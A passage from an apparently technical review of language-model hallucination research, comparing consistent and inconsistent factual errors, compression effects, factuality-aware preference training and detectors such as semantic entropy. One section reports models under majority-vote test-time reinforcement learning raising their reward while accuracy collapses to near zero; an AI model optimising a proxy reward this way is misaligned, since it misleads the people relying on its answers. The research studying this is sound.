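They interpret the table as showing a peak at 32%, and say that heavier compression makes the model collapse onto wrong answers. But agreement rises again in the last row, and they report no accuracy figures, although they insist that agreement should always be reported with accuracy.

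A second test compared the original model with the version that had lost 32% of its parameters, using 50 arithmetic prompts and 50 factual ones, each with ten paraphrases. Agreement rose slightly on arithmetic, from 0.296 to 0.316, but fell on factual questions, from 0.440 to 0.232. These results do not match the first table, where the original model's score is lower than both of its scores here and the compressed model's score is much higher than both of its scores here. The first table must come from different prompts or a different scoring method, which the paper does not describe.

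Flouro and Chadwick attribute the fall on factual questions to a collapse onto "stable but wrong answers", but compression more likely damaged the model's factual knowledge and left its answers more scattered. A stable collapse would have raised agreement across the ten paraphrases of each prompt, and agreement fell. The most common answer covered 2.3 paraphrases on average, down from 4.4, and the proportion of prompts with less than 50% agreement rose from 64% to 90%.

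One of their examples does fit their explanation. When asked for the largest planet, the original model gave answers including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, while the compressed model answered "the largest planet is the sun" to six of ten paraphrases of the question. Compression can therefore make a model more consistently wrong, but the averages suggest that this was not the usual outcome on factual questions.

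### Whether a repeated error is a hallucination

Flouro and Chadwick use "hallucination" only for answers that change when the prompt's wording changes. They classify a stable false answer as bias or missing knowledge. By their definition, a model that always calls Sydney the capital of Australia is wrong but does not hallucinate.

They draw this distinction because developers may be able to make unstable answers more consistent without teaching the model anything new, whereas correcting a stable false answer may require new knowledge. However, the definition guarantees that the paper's title is true, because it counts only errors that come from variance as hallucinations. Under this definition, the compressed model's repeated answer about the sun would even count as an improvement.

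Other researchers also count repeated errors as hallucinations. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) distinguishes "transient" hallucinations, which vary between samples, from "stubborn" ones, in which the model repeats the same false answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a confident wrong answer, whether or not it recurs, and excludes answers that express uncertainty. Of the 91 papers it audited with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error.

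Researchers don't even use the names for the subtypes consistently. Kim and colleagues call an error a "confabulation" if no rewording or change of settings produces the right answer. *Rethinking Hallucinations* notes that earlier work had used the same word for random errors.

Including both consistent and inconsistent errors makes sense because both can mislead people. *Rethinking Hallucinations* argues that changing answers may confuse users and weaken their trust, while a repeated falsehood can spread misinformation. A user who checks an answer by asking again may notice an inconsistent error but not a consistent one.

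### Sampling variance and rewording variance

Repeated sampling and rewording can give opposite impressions of the same model. Suppose two more models, C and D, can answer only "Canberra" or "Sydney", and researchers ask each of them the question in two ways:

| | Chance of "Canberra", first wording | Chance of "Canberra", second wording | Variance from sampling | Variance from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
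| Model C | 55% | 55% | 0.495 | 0 |
| Model D | 99% | 1% | 0.020 | 0.480 |

The two kinds of variance add up to the total. Model C is almost undecided, but when it always gives its most probable answer, it names Canberra both times and gets a perfect paraphrase consistency of 1. Model D looks certain when researchers sample many answers to one wording, but its answer depends almost entirely on the wording.

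Real models also make mistakes like Model D's. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on cases where a model answers a question correctly but fails on a paraphrase. A model can be confident in a false answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9% to 43% of such answers, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports about 20% for a Mistral model in one setting.

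Studies often combine the two sources of variance or change something other than the question's wording. For MMLU and the science questions, Hägele and colleagues used ten sets of worked examples and three samples per set, so their variance comes from both the examples and the sampling. *Rethinking Hallucinations* removed sampling and changed the form of the prompt, for instance by reordering the answer options. Since results can depend on these choices, researchers who claim that a model's errors are consistent need to specify what they varied.

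### How common consistent factual errors are

The proportion of errors that are consistent depends heavily on the test. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict one, in which an error is self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer.

Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

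These counts depend on the sampling temperature, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.5. A temperature below 1 makes a model favour its most probable answers more strongly. If a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative a probability of 0.2, all 15 samples would give that wrong answer about 4% of the time at a temperature of 1, but about 40% of the time at 0.5. The differences between models are more informative than the counts themselves, because the temperature was the same for every model.

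Self-consistent errors are also hard to detect. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy separated correct answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. This is expected because semantic entropy is low whenever the samples agree, whether they are right or wrong.

Kim and colleagues varied the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions without documents, and classified the ones that the models first answered wrongly. The table shows their results with ten paraphrases:

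| Outcome across all versions | Instructions asking only for an answer | With an instruction allowing "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never correct, never uncertain | 36% | 4% |
| Never correct, uncertain at least once | 2% | 32% |

The 36% includes every question whose answers were all wrong, even if the mistakes differed, so it doesn't measure how often the models repeat a false answer. The fall to 4% suggests that most of these errors were not firm misconceptions, since the models expressed uncertainty at least once when an instruction allowed it.

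The 62% also does not mean that voting would correct most errors. Across 30 paraphrases, Gemma answered the median question in that category correctly only 17% of the time, and Llama 13%. Such a question can still resemble Model A, with one wrong answer far more common than the right one. An error may still be easier to fix if the model answers correctly under a few wordings. Averaged across uncertainty-based methods, 29.5% of detected errors in the first category became correct, compared with 3.9% in the second.

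Subject matter may also affect how consistent errors are. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across prompts, while those on Med-HALT, a medical test, varied much more. Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer on about 60% of the Med-HALT questions, although its overall accuracy barely changed. Persistent errors make sense on TruthfulQA because it targets common misconceptions. But the researchers reordered the worked examples for TruthfulQA and the answer options for Med-HALT, so some of the difference may come from the type of reordering.

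Shen and Yao studied multiple-choice questions on which a vote among 20 samples had failed. They found that the incorrect samples often concentrated on one option, and in many cases all of them chose it. This concentration was higher in larger models and in models trained for reasoning. Selecting questions this way exaggerates how often wrong answers agree, because a vote is more likely to fail when they do.

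The same consistent error does not usually appear in every model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This low overlap suggests that many of these errors come from how a particular model learned rather than from misconceptions common to all models. However, the Llama model is much larger and probably knew some of the answers, so the result does not show that models of equal ability rarely share mistakes.

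In longer answers, a random error can become consistent within a single response. After a model samples a wrong date, it continues from text containing that date and may make further errors that fit it, even if a new response might give the correct date. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a supported one, with larger ratios in larger models.

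Chakrabarti also reports that the variance share rose from 31% to 49% as Qwen3 models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' results, but the two studies measure different things. Chakrabarti compares the probabilities that a model and a stronger model give to each possible next token, and measures how much the gap varies between tokens. This comparison misses any false answer that both models favor with equal probability, whereas Tan and colleagues would count it as a self-consistent error.

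## Can these objectives tell the two kinds of error apart?

Flouro and Chadwick argue that factuality-aware training cannot distinguish a model that settles on a wrong answer from one whose answers keep changing, citing F-DPO as an example. They reason that such methods optimise correctness and calibration but use only one answer per prompt, so neither training nor evaluation measures whether the model would answer a reworded question the same way. They did not test this experimentally, and F-DPO's loss does not target calibration, but the loss formula is enough to check most of the argument.

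### What a factuality label leaves out

Model A and Model B are each right 30% of the time. Model A gives the same wrong answer the other 70% of the time, while Model B spreads that 70% evenly over seven wrong answers. Suppose each model trains on a pair containing the correct answer and one of its own wrong answers. The labels are 0 and 1 in both pairs, so F-DPO applies the same margin. The separation $m$ also starts at 0 for both, because it compares each model with its own frozen copy. Both pairs therefore start with the same loss and gradient weight, even though Model A gives the rejected answer a probability of 0.7 and Model B only 0.1.

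Flouro and Chadwick are therefore right about the label, which marks an answer as false but gives no information about how often the model would repeat it.

They are also right about the evaluation, because Chaduvula and colleagues graded one response to each prompt, so Models A and B would have the same expected hallucination rate. *Rethinking Hallucinations* reports a real case like this on Med-HALT, the medical test. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct answered 34.8% and 34.6% of the questions correctly, but reordering the options changed Llama2's answer on 60.5% of questions and Llama3's on 31.0%.

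The same pair can nevertheless affect the two models very differently. In the simplified model behind the squeezing effect, suppose one training step raises the correct answer's score by 1 and lowers the rejected answer's score by 1. The table shows how often each model is then right:

| Rejected answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% |
| A wrong answer the model gives | 76% | 56% |
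| A wrong answer the model never gives | 54% | 54% |

Model A gains 22 points more when the rejected answer is its own error. The choice matters little for Model B, because each wrong answer makes up only a small share of its errors and most of the improvement comes from raising the probability of the correct answer. A synthetic negative that misses the model's own mistake therefore reduces the gain more when the model's errors are consistent. Real responses contain many tokens, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

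The training step also reduces both kinds of error, as measured with the decomposition from Hägele and colleagues. When the rejected answer is one the model gives, Model A's squared bias falls from 0.98 to 0.12 and its variance from 0.42 to 0.36. Model B's squared bias falls from 0.56 to 0.22 and its variance from 0.84 to 0.66. A loss can reduce both kinds of error without distinguishing between them, since both terms would be zero if training made the correct answer certain.

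### Frequency in sampled answers

A set of sampled pairs can show how often a model repeats an error, which a single pair can't. Suppose developers sample ten short answers from each model and get three right and seven wrong. FactTune would compare every pair of answers and drop ties, which leaves 21 pairs for each model if the labels come from an accurate reference. For Model A, the same wrong answer is the rejected one in all 21 pairs. For Model B, each wrong answer is rejected in only three pairs if it appears once in the sample. The loss averages over pairs, so training penalizes Model A's repeated error seven times as often as any one of Model B's errors. Online methods such as GRPO also keep this information and update it as the model changes.

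Developers lose most of this information if they keep only one pair per question, as Mask-DPO does. Model A's pair would still contain the one error it repeats, while Model B's would cover one in seven of its errors. Training would still target Model A's bias, but nobody could tell from the pair alone that the error was consistent.

F-DPO is more likely to miss a consistent error. Its false answers come from a corrupting model and an existing collection, so how often an error appears in the data may not match how often the model being trained makes it.

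Some methods that teach abstention use repeated samples from the model. RLKF counts how many samples are correct, but it would put Models A and B in the same category, because both are right some of the time. FAITH also measures the entropy of the answers, so it can separate a model that names Sydney six times out of six from one that names several wrong cities. This is a limited exception to Flouro and Chadwick's claim. In six samples, Models A and B would each have about an 88% chance of giving at least one correct answer and more than one distinct answer, so FAITH would usually put both in the same state. Its reward also adds the same bonus to every answer to a question, so the distinction reaches the model only through the prompt.

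### Three sources of labels

Where the labels come from matters more than the form of the loss. The table shows how three sources would treat the two models, given enough samples:

| Source of labels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reference | Favours the correct answer | Favours the correct answer |
| Majority agreement | Favours the repeated wrong answer | Favours the correct answer |
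| FactTune's confidence score | 0.7 for right and wrong answers alike | 0.3 for right and wrong answers alike |

An outside reference works for both models because it does not depend on what either model tends to say. It fails only where it is wrong or incomplete, or where the checker misreads it.

References can have a different effect when a model consults them while answering. When *Rethinking Hallucinations* added Wikipedia search to the models it tested, accuracy improved, but some of the remaining bias turned into variance: many errors that had been the same under every wording of a question became inconsistent. A likely reason is that different wordings retrieved different documents, since retrieval varied most on the questions with inconsistent answers.

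Majority agreement treats the most common of several sampled answers as correct. With 16 samples from Model A, the wrong answer makes up more than half of the samples about 93% of the time, and with 64 samples, more than 99.9% of the time.

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) extends the idea to long texts. It builds preference pairs by checking how consistently individual facts appear across several samples, without using an outside reference. A false date that appears in most of the samples would therefore count in a response's favour.

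By contrast, the confidence score that Tian and colleagues used in FactTune is the share of samples in the largest group, whether or not the original claim belongs to that group. All of Model A's answers therefore score 0.7, including the correct one, and all of Model B's score 0.3. Within one question, the score does not favour right or wrong answers.

It does affect which subjects the model writes about. Suppose one model behaves like Model A when asked for a musician's year of birth and like Model B when asked who first taught them. A biography that gives the year scores 0.7 for that claim, and one that names a teacher scores 0.3, although each claim has a 70% chance of being false. DPO would then train the model to mention the year, whether or not it is correct. Tian and colleagues also tried using the entropy of the groups instead of the largest share. Entropy would rank the two subjects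 in the same order (0.61 for the year and 1.97 for the teacher, where lower means more consistent).

The score is still useful if models tend to be more accurate on the subjects where they are more consistent. FactTune's confidence labels reduced errors in biographies, which suggests that this is often true of biographical facts. It is less likely to be true of questions chosen to provoke misconceptions.

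*Rethinking Hallucinations* tested four hallucination detectors, all based on a model's uncertainty or on agreement between its samples, on 16 models and three benchmarks. Average detector scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, but between correct and incorrect answers in only 6, none of them on TruthfulQA. The paper concludes that the detectors measure consistency and not correctness. Those 6 results make that conclusion too strong, but the detectors clearly tracked consistency better than correctness.

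### Training on a majority vote

Researchers have tested majority labels most directly in *test-time reinforcement learning*, mainly on mathematics. In this method, a model samples several answers to a question without an answer key, and a program rewards the samples that match the most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

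*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong majority answer reinforces itself. Rewarding that answer makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin, while correct samples receive no reward. The paper also found that wrong majorities were much more frequent on harder benchmarks.

This training would remove all variance from both models. Model B's error would fall from 1.40 to 0 because it would always be right, while Model A's would rise from 1.40 to 2 because it would always be wrong. Both would get a perfect score on a test that measures only consistency.

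Two experiments show this kind of collapse. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes until nearly all of its answers were "1". The model's average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The paper then left the tokens of the final answer out of the update, so that training acted only on the reasoning before them. With that change, accuracy stayed close to the level reached with true labels.

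*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME25, a set of competition problems. The majority answer was almost never correct, even at the start, but the share of samples that agreed with it still rose towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

Wrong majorities do not always do this much damage. Wilson (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, points out that all questions share the same model weights. At practical batch sizes, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels therefore cause harm mainly when they push the weights in the same direction across many questions. Unrelated effects largely cancel out in a large batch, however many labels are wrong.

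In five models, Wilson found that errors from majority votes were no more aligned with one another than errors from random rewards. The majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the update from true labels, within measurement error. This held at every stage of training Wilson examined, but only for the next update from that stage. Training on true labels still ended with higher accuracy.

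These results are compatible with the collapse in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, where the errors did share a pattern because the model gave the same wrong answer to many different questions. Factual errors could share a pattern or be unrelated. A model that confuses capitals with largest cities would name Sydney for Australia, Toronto for Canada and Istanbul for Turkey, and majority labels might strengthen the whole pattern. Unrelated mistakes about dates would be more likely to cancel out. Wilson's argument suggests this distinction, but the experiments above did not test it on factual questions.

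Several methods try to avoid wrong majorities by rejecting weak ones. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the most common answer only when the votes are concentrated on it and the runner-up is well behind, and otherwise gives no positive reward. This prevents a problem specific to GRPO, which gives large updates to the few samples that match a weak majority. *RESTRAIN* (2025) treats every sampled answer as a possible label, not only the most common one, and penalises all the samples when even the most common answer has too few votes.

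Both methods suit questions on which the model's wrong answers are scattered and no answer has much support. They protect less against Model A's error. In ten typical samples, Model A's wrong answer gets seven votes and the correct answer gets three, while Model B's correct answer gets three votes and each of its rivals gets about one. A rule that required half the votes would accept Model A's error and reject Model B's correct answer. *RESTRAIN* would still leave some weight on Model A's correct answer, but only outside evidence can show that the majority is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds such evidence by weighting votes according to checks with an external tool.

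### When every sample agrees

Ordinary preference training can also make a model's answers more alike, even when the reward does not mention agreement. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured this on the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1, with a limit of 40 tokens per answer. A program then grouped answers with similar wording and counted the questions on which all ten fell into one group. The table shows the share of these questions, with the average number of groups in brackets:

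| Model family | Pretrained only | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Zephyr | 0.0% (9.28) | 1.5% (8.63) | 4.0% (8.01) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3 | 0.0% (9.46) | 0.0% (9.02) | 0.5% (9.31) |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% (9.26) | Not available | 28.5% (3.58) |

The Zephyr results do not clearly support Liu's conclusion that DPO causes the loss of diversity and SFT does not. SFT and DPO reduced the average number of groups by almost the same amount, and the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% amounts to five questions. In Tulu-3, the answers became slightly more varied after the preference stage, which also included reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Qwen3-14B changed far more than the other two, but its developers did not release a version with SFT alone, so it is unclear which stage was responsible. Two other assistants, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct,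 had rates of 5.5% and 1.0%. The effect evidently depends on the training recipe and the model.

The percentages also depend heavily on how the program groups answers. Liu's main method compares the pairs of neighbouring characters in two answers and treats the answers as equivalent if they share at least 40% of those pairs. By that measure, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" are about 70% similar, so they would count as the same answer. Preference training could therefore raise the rate by making the model's phrasing more uniform, even if its factual claims varied as much as before.

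When Liu used other models to test whether the answers implied one another, the rate for Qwen3-14B on the same 200 questions was only 6% to 9%. A method based on numerical representations of meaning instead raised the rate from 40% to 79% on a set of 790 questions. Longer answers also agreed less. On 50 questions, Qwen3-14B's rate fell from 32% with a limit of 40 tokens to 8% with a limit of 200.

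Checking whether samples agree cannot detect errors on questions where every sample agrees. Semantic entropy is zero on all of these questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, no better than chance. Liu found that the entropy of the model's token probabilities did slightly better on them, with an AUROC of 0.603.

This also limits the use of agreement as a label. If a model's answers are very uniform, a confidence score computed from them would be close to 1 for most claims and would hardly separate good responses from bad ones. FactTune avoided much of this risk by computing confidence from samples of Llama-1, a pretrained model without preference training.

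The loss of variety is consistent with the squeezing effect, in which DPO concentrates probability on answers the model already favours, but Liu's experiments do not test that explanation or show whether the models became more consistently wrong. Liu counted groups of answers without checking whether they were correct, and a model that had learned the right answer would also give it ten times out of ten. All three recipes were ordinary ones for training assistants. Zephyr's preference pairs, for example, came from UltraFeedback, a general dataset without the factuality labels that F-DPO adds. F-DPO could have a stronger or weaker effect on variety, depending on whether its large margin or its better labels matter more.

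### Training on several wordings

Another way to reduce inconsistency is to train on several versions of the same question. *RoParQ* (2025) does this with multiple-choice questions and SFT. The instructions require the model to restate the question in its own words, write a paraphrase, and check that it would choose the same option for both. This check could catch a model whose answer depends on the wording, but a model with a firm misconception would pass it. Only the answers in the training data could correct that misconception.

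No study appears to have measured accuracy and consistency together before and after factuality-aware preference training. The closest evidence comes from *Hallucination-R1*, which used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It first trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause another model to answer wrongly. It then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrases of short factual questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset.

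For the test, the researchers wrote eight paraphrases of each question and kept those that a judge model rated as equivalent to the original. The table, calculated from the published scores, groups the questions by how the tested model did across their paraphrases. PopQA is another set of factual questions, which they did not use for training.

| Result across paraphrases | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after |
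|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.8% | 8.1% | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| Sometimes right | 20.5% | 15.0% | 32.2% | 18.5% |
| Never right | 75.7% | 77.0% | 61.7% | 64.6% |

Training made the model much more consistent. The share of questions it always answered correctly more than doubled on both sets, while accuracy on individual paraphrases rose from 14.3% to 17.0% on PopQA and from 21.2% to 26.4% on SimpleQuestions. The researchers take this to mean that the model became more reliable on facts it could already recall, without learning many new ones. Similar changes appeared when three other models wrote the test paraphrases, so the model had not just adapted to one generator's style. However, the researchers only compared Qwen3-8B before and after training, so ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, without the difficult paraphrases, might have produced part of the gain.

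The last row shows a decline that average accuracy does not capture. On some questions, the model went from being right under at least one wording to being wrong under all of them. With paraphrases written by DeepSeek-V3, the share of SimpleQuestions items that it never answered correctly rose by about six points. The published scores do not show whether the model gave the same wrong answer across wordings of a question, so it could have learned a new consistent error or given several different wrong answers.

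The same test would work for F-DPO if researchers recorded the wrong answers as well as counting them, since only the recorded answers would distinguish a model like A from a model like B.
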